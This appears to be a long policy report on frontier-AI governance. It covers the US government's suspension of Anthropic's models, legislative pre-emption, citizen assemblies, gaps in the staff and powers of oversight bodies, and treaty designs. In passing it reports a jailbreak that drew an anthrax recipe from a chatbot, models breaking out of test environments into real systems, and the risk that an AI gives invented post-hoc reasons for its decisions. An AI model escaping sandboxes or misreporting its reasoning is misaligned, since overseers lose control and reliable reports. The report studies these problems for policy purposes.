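A president can act within hours on secret information and, unlike a trustee or an agency head, has won a national election. If a new model were found to be able to shut down power grids, few people would want to wait for a committee hearing. The worry is that a power to act quickly and in secret is easy to abuse.

The executive order of June 2, 2026, as published in the Federal Register, made its early-access framework voluntary and said developers would work with officials to select the "trusted partners" that get models next. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought the order provided the basis for a workable system but should have been mandatory.

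Ten days later, the administration showed that it did not need the framework to stop a release. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Officials had told the company only verbally about a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, this amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do.

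Anthropic is not a neutral source, and the government may have known more than it told the company. But outsiders cannot judge a recall without seeing the reasons for it.

Bove reports that the government then let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, before lifting the remaining restrictions at the end of June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

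OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, because the government had asked it not to release the model widely. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch it broadly.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. He made the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and again in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), written for Lawfare. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation published a similar judgement in *What Should Be Done* (2026), whose author had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

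The word "licensing" seems fair, even though the order rules out any mandatory licence and there are only two cases. A company that has watched the government withdraw a rival's best model will not treat the next request as optional.

Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar, but he worries that no public rule limits what officials do next. They could secretly give one political party's campaign early access to a new model and refuse the other's, or hold back a company's release while approving its competitor's. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* criticizes this way of governing for relying on broad discretion and bypassing ordinary procedure. Export controls make that easy because the 2018 law behind them exempts most decisions from the usual public comment requirements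 and the usual kind of court review.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In November, The Information reported that it was still refusing to release details ("Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework"). Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the questions in a hacking test were public, developers could train for them and attackers could learn from them. But officials could publish how much risk they are willing to accept without revealing the questions, and citizens have as much right to an opinion on that risk as the director of the National Security Agency.

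### Legislatures

Both Anthropic and Conner want a statute that lets the government block a dangerous model. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps power for Congress to overrule the decision. This would let the executive act quickly while someone else sets the purpose.

The case for legislatures is that voters can remove legislators, opponents can argue in public before a law is passed, and courts can enforce it afterwards. Legislators are also supposed to weigh one group's interests against another's, which experts have no particular authority to do. Critics commonly object that legislatures are slow, know little about the subject and often fail to agree. Congress, for example, still has not passed a general law on frontier models.

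State legislatures, notably in California and New York, have moved faster, which raises the question of which legislature should decide. A federal law can override state laws, a power called pre-emption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also sought to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous.

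The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has contested every federal move of this kind since then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports its position that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's AI laws. EPIC has a strong case about the president, because an executive order can start lawsuits and attach conditions to some grants but cannot repeal a statute. Agencies can sometimes override state law, but only with power that Congress has given them.

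Congress could set the goal directly. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that it would also write existing federal programmes into law. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive after Democratic gains in November's midterm elections, but thinks a federal standard has become more possible.

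Supporters of pre-emption have an underrated democratic argument. Companies train one model for the whole country, so a strict California law can determine what Texans may use, even though Texans don't vote for California's legislature. Moving the decision to Congress would give voters in every state a say. But this argument only works if Congress makes the decision. If it forbids state rules and puts little in their place, it leaves the choice to unelected companies for three years.

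### Asking citizens directly

Organisers can also bypass politicians and ask the people who will live with the results. They can choose participants by lot, so that people without lobbyists are heard, and give all participants time to learn. But the organisers choose the questions, and somebody else usually decides what to do with the answers.

In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI system should follow. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on other people's statements. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with the list Anthropic had written itself. A small model trained on the public's version did about as well on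 language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias in tests. The project had little lasting effect on Anthropic's product. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights.

OpenAI tried something similar for its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and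 pseudoscience.

The 80% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec. The company chose the prompts, participants had to be able to read English, and nobody asked them afterward whether the proposed changes were what they meant. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override the others.

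To its credit, the company lists legitimacy among the project's limitations. Both experiments helped show what people want from a chatbot, but neither company asked participants whether it should build its next model or how much risk of catastrophe would be acceptable.

A citizens' assembly can take on a question of that size because its members meet for days and question experts. In 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU's Council, it convened a panel of 60 randomly selected residents to discuss AI. They met between February and April, but negotiators had agreed on the AI Act the previous December. An assembly has much more influence if it meets before the decision is made and policymakers have promised to respond. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, a parliamentary committee considered the recommendation, and two-thirds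 of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. No assembly on AI has had a comparable effect.

Polls reach many more people but give them seconds to think. In Anthropic's survey, these shares of Americans trusted each group to make decisions about how AI is developed and used:

| Group | Share who trust it to decide |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
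| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

Anthropic, an AI company, paid for this survey, though it is hard to see how the company benefits from coming last. The Pew Research Center, which has no commercial interest in AI, found similar attitudes in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, and about as many doubted that the government would regulate it effectively.

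The 43% is at most weak support for Brennan, because it is less than half and the question does not separate estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Someone may want an independent scientist to test a model but not to decide what the country should give up for safety. More strikingly, 71% want the government involved in AI, although only 20% trust the federal government to make the decisions. These answers are compatible, because people may want a government that acts under rules and faces checks, and 29% put independent watchdogs "with real power" among their top three ways to make AI serve humanity.

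### People without a vote

None of these bodies is accountable to people outside its own country. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, the staff of a hospital in Mumbai could not have voted against the decision or appealed to a member of Congress, and they probably could not have got an American court to hear their case. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points out that American release rules affect other countries' access to frontier models and their independence in AI. Approving a dangerous model could be worse. If the US government approved a model that then caused a worldwide disaster, only about 4% of the people harmed would be Americans.

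In *After the Revolution?* (1970), Dahl discussed the principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. This would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything, since a change in American interest rates also affects farmers in Kenya. A narrower version gives a say only to people the government can coerce. It would arguably include a foreigner whom the government forbids to use a model, but would exclude a foreigner whom the model harms. A country cannot settle who should have a say by voting, because someone must first decide who gets to vote.

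Governments could still do a good deal without solving the philosophical problem. A legislature that sets an acceptable-risk threshold could require officials to count deaths abroad the same as deaths at home. It could also require them to warn other governments before approving or withdrawing a widely used model, and let foreigners sue for damage in its courts. These rules would depend on the goodwill of legislators whose voters may not care, and the next legislature could repeal them. Foreign governments that want firmer protection will have to negotiate an agreement.

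## What expertise AI policy needs and who has it

No matter who sets the goal of AI oversight, other people have to turn it into rules that work. Expertise may not entitle anyone to choose the goal, but a government without enough expertise will probably fail to achieve the goal it chose.

A law might require only that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. Making that law work would take at least six kinds of knowledge, and lacking each one would make it fail in a different way.

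### What a testing law needs

Policy drafters who don't know how developers train and test models might conclude that a model is safe because it refuses a dangerous request once. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the UK's AI Security Institute asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, but it eventually gave them a recipe after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts.

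An AI law written without security experts could cause accidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into real systems during tests. If legislators require more tests but set no standard for the test environment, models will have more opportunities to escape from it.

A lawyer who has enforced rules against large companies would notice that a rule requiring developers to test a model doesn't require the model to pass. The developer could find a danger, file the result and release the model anyway. It could also avoid the test by keeping the model for internal use, a gap the AI Act already has.

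Knowledge of the affected field matters because a machine-learning engineer usually can't tell whether an answer about chemistry would help a poisoner. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts selected the questions and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly; the best answered about two-thirds correctly. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

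AI policy needs diplomats when models are used across borders. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can assess a system's safety properly without access to it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that people in Washington can interpret this as pressure to hand over sensitive American technology. A diplomat who understood both governments would anticipate this dispute and might suggest that the two sides compare test methods instead.

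People already affected by AI know things that none of these experts do. A man who lost his housing benefit because a program misread his payslips can tell legislators that the letter ending it gave no reason, and that the official on the phone could not overrule the computer. Caputo thinks such local knowledge improves an agency's decisions, which is one reason American agencies take public comments on draft rules. If nobody asks people like him, "dangerous capabilities" will probably mean weapons and hacking, and testers will never look for problems like his.

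### Where the experts work

Most people who can test frontier models well work for the companies that build them. According to Asia Society, small teams at the leading laboratories have the deepest knowledge. Public bodies have far less, and they differ greatly in size and power. The British figures below come from the AI Security Institute itself, the American budget from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and the European head count from Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

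| Body | Capacity | What it can require of a company |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | Nothing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million a year | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | 36 people in the unit that evaluates models | Documents, access to models, changes, fines |
| UN scientific panel | 40 members | Nothing |

Asia Society calls this mismatch an "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both the United States and China, where the people who understand the models best often cannot make decisions about them. Europe has the reverse problem. Its AI Office has strong powers but only about a third as many evaluators as the British institute has technical staff.

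The British institute has the best record. According to The New York Times, it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in only about six hours. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. The newspaper also reports that the institute's researchers aren't told how companies train their top models, but the institute describes its access to companies' "development approaches" as privileged. Both may be true if companies share some of their methods but not the most commercially valuable ones.

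In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute. Even with more money, the institute still relies on a few people. Jade Leung, who helped build its research capability, was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

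The American center has had a much worse year. It has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director. In April, the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that the head of the center's parent agency took over as acting director. In June, officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

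Moving closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention, but it makes a favourable result harder for outsiders to trust, especially if the center doesn't publish it. Congress may make the center more secure by establishing it in law. In June, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would do this and provide $20 million a year. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many critical technical experts the center could hire. He admitted that nobody yet knew how much money or how many experts the center needed.

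*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics in Brussels are complaining about the pace and resources of enforcement. Eight think tanks want 160 enforcement staff by 2030, more than four times the present 36, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), published by the Czech site AI Founders. The site expects such a small team to act mostly on complaints rather than inspect companies systematically. National authorities, which will enforce most of the high-risk rules, are further behind. By March 2026, only eight member states had named their single point of contact to the Commission, a step due the previous August.

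The UN's panel has 40 experts, whom the Secretary-General proposes after an open call and the General Assembly appoints for three years. They serve as individuals, not as government representatives, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They may not cover military AI, and their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They could write that current tests miss a certain danger, but not tell governments to require better ones. The panel has no right to demand evidence, so its brief on the summer's incidents relied on what others had disclosed.

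### Depending on the companies

All these bodies rely on the companies they watch. The British and American testers see a model before release only if its developer agrees, and a developer that disliked a published finding could be slower to agree next time. That risk can influence what testers publish even if no developer makes a threat. The EU can compel disclosure, but Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that even the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

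Oversight bodies also recruit staff from AI laboratories. The British institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People who spent years at a laboratory know where its tests are weak, but they may also have adopted its view of acceptable risk.

Companies increasingly supply the tools as well. Britain is spending £100 million on a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits to use their models. The lab will look for biological threats and won't regulate either company, and the credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value. Still, the government will find it harder to be strict with two firms that could contribute twice as much to the lab as it does.

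DualChem raises a similar problem. Scale built it under a research agreement with the American center, which chose chemistry as the subject. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government has to make the policy decisions and needs its own tests, because models learn to do well on widely distributed ones. But in 2025 Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of Scale. A government test is less independent if a company whose models will be tested owns almost half of the firm that wrote it.

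*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), Clayton is one of the force's four leaders, and it has no statutory authority. Industry would bring the knowledge needed to write the standards, but a government that cannot test models itself could not tell whether those standards were any good.

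Companies sometimes depend on the government too, and this is when government testers are in the strongest position. Since April 2024, the US nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting. A private company could not write that test alone, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

### What might reduce the dependence

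The most direct remedy is to make companies disclose information. On August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office gained powers to obtain documents, evaluate models, order changes and fine developers. 高 (2026) describes these powers in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai. Three weeks later, the office sent model developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is too early to know whether the answers revealed anything new.

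This arrangement has a clear advantage over voluntary access because a company can't withdraw when it dislikes the results. But officials still need to know what to ask for and how to read a technical reply. The office has also opened channels for public complaints, companies that build on others' models, and whistleblowers. These channels may be worth more than their modest cost, because an engineer inside a laboratory can tell the office what it has failed to ask about.

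Independent evaluators such as METR can supply skills that governments lack. Their independence depends on who pays them, who chooses them and who can stop them from publishing. METR's reviews of Anthropic were unusually thorough, but Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the first one. A government could remove much of this dependence on developers by choosing the evaluator itself, guaranteeing access by law, and charging the developer a set fee regardless of the result.

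Governments can also pay more. The British institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. Some of them call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. Public salaries will never match the companies' offers, so the institute has to attract people by offering early access to models and the chance to influence policy.

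The United States is trying to recruit on a larger scale through the US Tech Force, which the federal personnel office announced in December 2025. It aims to hire about 1,000 technologists a year for one or two years each. In *US Tech Force*, LawAI finds the plan promising but doubts it will be easy to carry out. Security clearances usually take two to six months or more, and agencies have to pay the fellows from their own budgets. In an earlier federal fellowship, half of the finalists over ten years never got a federal post. The programme also focuses mainly on modernising old computer systems and helping agencies adopt AI. Its list of projects does not include evaluating frontier models, though LawAI thinks such work would fit and might attract better applicants.

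About thirty companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, have agreed to support the scheme, and most of its managers will probably come from them. Company nominees must resign or take unpaid leave. The organisers expect that nominees can usually keep shares they have not yet fully earned, subject to review. Federal rules bar officials from decisions that would unduly benefit them financially, so a manager with a large holding in OpenAI might have to stay out of the decisions where knowledge of OpenAI would help most.

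Selling the shares solves that problem but can mean giving up a lot of money. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At those values, and ignoring later share issues, each £10,000 of stock he sold would have grown to more than £2 million. Few people would give up that much, and requiring everyone to sell would exclude many of the best candidates. Governments could let recruits move their holdings into a broad index fund without an immediate tax bill, as American ethics law already allows for some officials.

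A conflict-of-interest rule should cover money and future jobs, because a recruit can give those up. Burns lost his post over his past work at Anthropic, which he had no way to change. If a government disqualifies people for having worked at a frontier company, it will have very few people left who know how to test a frontier model.

### A thousand participants in Brussels

Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, but the Act contains little detail on how. The Commission had independent experts, including Bengio, lead the drafting of a code of practice to provide that detail. The process had nearly 1,000 participants, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. The final version came out on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and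 security. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act.

The drafting process was a serious attempt to bring together most of the kinds of knowledge that a testing law needs. Engineers could explain what was feasible, and authors and civil society groups could describe harms that engineers might overlook. However, the number of participants doesn't show whose comments changed the text. Developers had separate workshops with the drafters, and because the code is voluntary, they could refuse to sign it, as Meta did. This gave the drafters a reason to satisfy developers that didn't apply to anyone else. The part of the code that least needed developers' technical expertise was deciding how much risk is acceptable, and the code leaves that decision to them.

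The process for drafting the EU's technical standards for high-risk systems has drawn harsher criticism. The University of Turku reports complaints that it is opaque and that well-resourced technology companies could capture it. Drafting takes years of specialised meetings, and a charity for benefit claimants can't afford to send someone to all of them as a large company can.

### The wrong people in Geneva

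American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first formal talks on AI. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the poor result on a mismatch in the delegations' expertise. They write that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

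Asia Society agrees that the talks lacked the right people but describes the American side differently. It says that both governments relied on generalists and lacked institutions that understood frontier models and had authority over them. Both accounts describe an American side led by Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Such officials seem technical compared with diplomats from China's department for North America and Oceania, but much less so compared with people who test models professionally.

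Asia Society also thinks the staffing is the main reason the talks did not survive the change of American government in 2025. That seems too strong, since a new administration might well have dropped its predecessor's talks whoever had attended them. But delegates with working counterparts could at least have contacted them afterwards.

MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to pair senior officials with technical experts at the next talks. Matching experts across the two sides won't be straightforward because the American center is an agency, while its nearest Chinese equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes. The association does not test models itself, though some of its members do.

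### Letting AI do some of the work

If regulators can't hire enough experts, they could use AI to do part of the job. Caputo expects this to happen and looks to administrative law for limits, because legislatures already have a similar problem with expert agencies. He suggests three tasks that companies or governments might delegate:

- working out when a model needs a full risk evaluation;
- deciding where a limited team of testers should look for dangers;
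- allocating computing power among users.

Caputo would give an AI system a narrow task with clear instructions, much as Congress must give an agency an intelligible principle. If the system proposed a threshold for starting an evaluation, an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. Caputo would have people make or closely direct the most serious decisions, such as those on critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI.

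Courts also require agencies to give their real reasons for a decision, and reject justifications invented later. Caputo would ask the same of AI, and have it consider and answer public comments. He hopes researchers may eventually see more of an AI system's reasons than of an official's, partly by reading its written reasoning. That hope looks weaker than it did in 2025, because Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on such reasoning less and less. An AI system's fluent explanation might be invented after the decision, like the justifications courts reject.

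Delegating work to AI models could also make the AI Office more dependent on the companies it supervises. Those companies make the most capable models, so the office might use Anthropic's model to decide how closely to examine Anthropic. It could reduce that risk by giving the same documents to models from several developers, including an open model that it runs itself, and having staff check a random sample of the results.

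The safest tasks to delegate to AI are those where people can check an answer more easily than they could find it. An AI system could read 10,000 pages of a company's test records overnight and flag twenty passages that contradict its safety report, and an official could read those passages in a morning. But the official also needs to know what the system missed, which takes the expertise the office was short of. A regulator can use AI to make 36 experts more productive, but it would be unwise to employ fewer experts because of it.

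## What an international framework would need

A government has no right to send its AI experts into a laboratory abroad, and its domestic rules won't help if a foreign company's AI agents break into its hospitals' computers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that countries might also refuse to restrict their own companies unless they can see that their rivals are behaving similarly. An international agreement could address both problems, but it would need to include more than promises.

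### The parts and what fails without them

Suppose two countries, each with one frontier laboratory, sign a one-sentence treaty promising not to allow the release of a dangerous AI model.

An international framework would need an agreed goal. Without one, two governments could sign a treaty on dangerous AI and mean different things by "dangerous". One might mean models that people cannot control, and the other might mean models that criticise the government. Each could keep the treaty as it understood it and accuse the other of cheating. The choice of goal also affects the rest of the framework, including what inspectors can verify. By counting computer chips, they can learn who might be training a very capable model, but not whether hiring software treats women fairly.

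Suppose governments agree that the goal is human control, but one side's scientists think models could escape it in two years and the other's think ten. Without a shared scientific assessment, each government will suspect the other of shaping its forecast to suit its own industry. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals made since 2023 and cite research that calls shared scientific understanding a precondition for progress on climate change and biodiversity. It is clearly not sufficient, since climate change remains unsolved despite that understanding.

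The two countries also need common test standards. Changing the wording of a test's prompts can considerably alter a model's results, so the same model could pass in one country and fail in the other. Each country will probably give only its own testers full access to its companies' models, so the other will have to rely on results it cannot reproduce.

The treaty needs incident reporting because tests miss things. If one laboratory's agents find a new way out of a test environment and only its own government hears about it, the other laboratory may make the same mistake a month later. Scholefield and colleagues add that people may act only after concrete harm, so reports of real incidents could win support for stronger measures.

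So far, everything depends on each country keeping its word. Without verification, an honest government cannot tell whether it is the only one complying with the treaty. Breaches also need consequences, because exposure alone would do little more than embarrass the violator.

A country outside the treaty might host laboratories that want to avoid the treaty's rules. The dangerous work will move there unless the country has a reason to join, such as access to markets or chips, or a share of the benefits.

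Finally, the treaty needs a way to revise its rules as AI changes. If every parliament had to approve each revision, the treaty would be out of date most of the time.

Not every agreement needs all eight parts in full. Two countries could begin exchanging incident reports without inspectors or penalties, because neither loses much if the other holds something back. A ban on training powerful models needs all eight in full, because a country could gain a lot by cheating.

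### What a cheat would gain

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Whether this is right depends on how each government values the possible outcomes. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each government, a race between them is worth 1, and holding back while the other races is worth 0.

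If racing alone is worth 3, a government does best by holding back when it expects the other to do the same. If the other holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half. Verification could provide most of what a framework needs here, because each side mainly needs confidence that the other will hold back.

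If racing alone is worth 6, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, and verification without penalties is useless. The penalties would also have to be severe. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must be greater than 4, which is the whole value of mutual restraint.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from AI's potential to significantly amplify a state's power, which is closer to the second case. Someone who fears losing control of AI will put a much lower value on winning the race. Governments with the same opinion of inspectors could therefore still disagree about whether a treaty is workable, because they disagree about the danger.

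### Designs that work through trade

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would hold its own firms to shared minimum standards. Certified countries would ban imports of products that depend on AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them chips. A software firm in an uncertified country might then lose its European customers because of its own government's weak rules, and would have good reason to complain to that government.

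Aviation works roughly this way. If the American regulator finds that a country's oversight falls short of international standards, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States. Under this design, foreign inspectors also work through national regulators, so they don't get direct access to company secrets. Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor firms for them.

To be certified, a country would have to write the trade bans into its own law. Offenders would then be punished by default unless governments acted to prevent it. Trager and colleagues admit that this could backfire, because if one large market left, many others might follow. Their design also leaves out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could shelter a project by giving it to the army.

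Another weakness is that each country with a large AI industry would inspect its own leading companies. Hans Blix, who once led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), compared his agency's work to lift inspections and noted that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift might be less credible than one from an outside inspector.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) follows the nuclear model more closely. An international AI agency would set safeguards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members could export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Belfield argues that a few allies (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) control the supply chain, and that countries cannot stockpile chips for long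 because each generation soon goes out of date.

This is probably the best reason any of the designs gives a country to join. But Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, and concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and methods that need less computing power. It would also divide countries into those allowed to have frontier AI and those not allowed to, which supporters of fair access will dislike. The agency would have a dual mandate like the one that caused trouble at the American Atomic Energy Commission.

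### Starting from what countries already accept

A framework convention lets countries postpone the hardest arguments by first signing a broad treaty with loosely worded duties, then negotiating protocols that fill in the details. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, think this may be the most workable form of treaty for AI, but warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They prefer a hybrid that covers a wide range of issues and includes firm obligations from the start wherever states already agree.

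Past treaties show how much the follow-up to a framework convention matters. Countries signed a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and two and a half years later agreed to cut the chemicals damaging it. They adopted the climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets did not take effect until 2005.

Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI to be governed by a regime complex, a set of overlapping bodies with different members and no one in overall charge. They want it to build scientific understanding, set standards, share benefits and promote collective security. Much of this already exists in some form, including a UN panel for the science, a network of testing institutes, and rival American and Chinese groupings.

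Each body can choose the members it needs without waiting for a treaty. But Klein and Patrick note that bodies may duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and that dissatisfied countries can choose the body whose rules they prefer or set up a rival. They treat cyberspace governance as a warning. A regime complex could supply good science and incident reports, but a country that broke one body's rules could often find a more sympathetic one.

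### Designs that can stop a training run

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty under which AI safety institutes would test any model whose training exceeds a set amount of computing. The tests would take place during training, and if an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to make the company pause. Separate audits would cover information security and whether the company takes safety seriously. The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones, and would make no exception for an international laboratory.

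The conditional treaty's weak point is its tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot certify a system as safe, so it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof. Poor tests will let most models through if testers must prove that a model is dangerous, but they will stop nearly all models if developers must prove that a model is safe, which would make the treaty close to a ban. Scholefield and colleagues say that the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, which leans towards putting the burden on developers. The American institute would also have to halt an American company in the middle of a very expensive training run, although at present it can require nothing of a company.

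*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. It would track down existing chips and allow large groups of them only in monitored buildings. It would also restrict research that makes AI more capable. People could keep using existing models.

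The plan serves the goal of human control and backs it with enforcement measures against any country that tries to build superintelligence. These would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project. The plan also requires more of governments than any other design. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet the political will for the plan and propose reaching it in stages.

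*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) proposes constraints on the process of developing and deploying frontier AI, and argues that states can verify these constraints, report on them and have them independently audited. A process is easier to audit than a capability. Inspectors can establish that a laboratory ran a required review before starting its next model, even if nobody can measure how dangerous that model is. But a laboratory can follow every step and still build a dangerous model.

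A single international body could also develop the most advanced AI, which would leave it with no rival to race against. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare this kind of monopoly with a non-proliferation regime and a regime based on verification, and conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible. Several proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' review include a joint laboratory for models above 10<sup>23</sup> or 10<sup>24</sup> operations. An essay in Lawfare adds that the United States would give up little by sharing a model with China, because it would still have its own copy.

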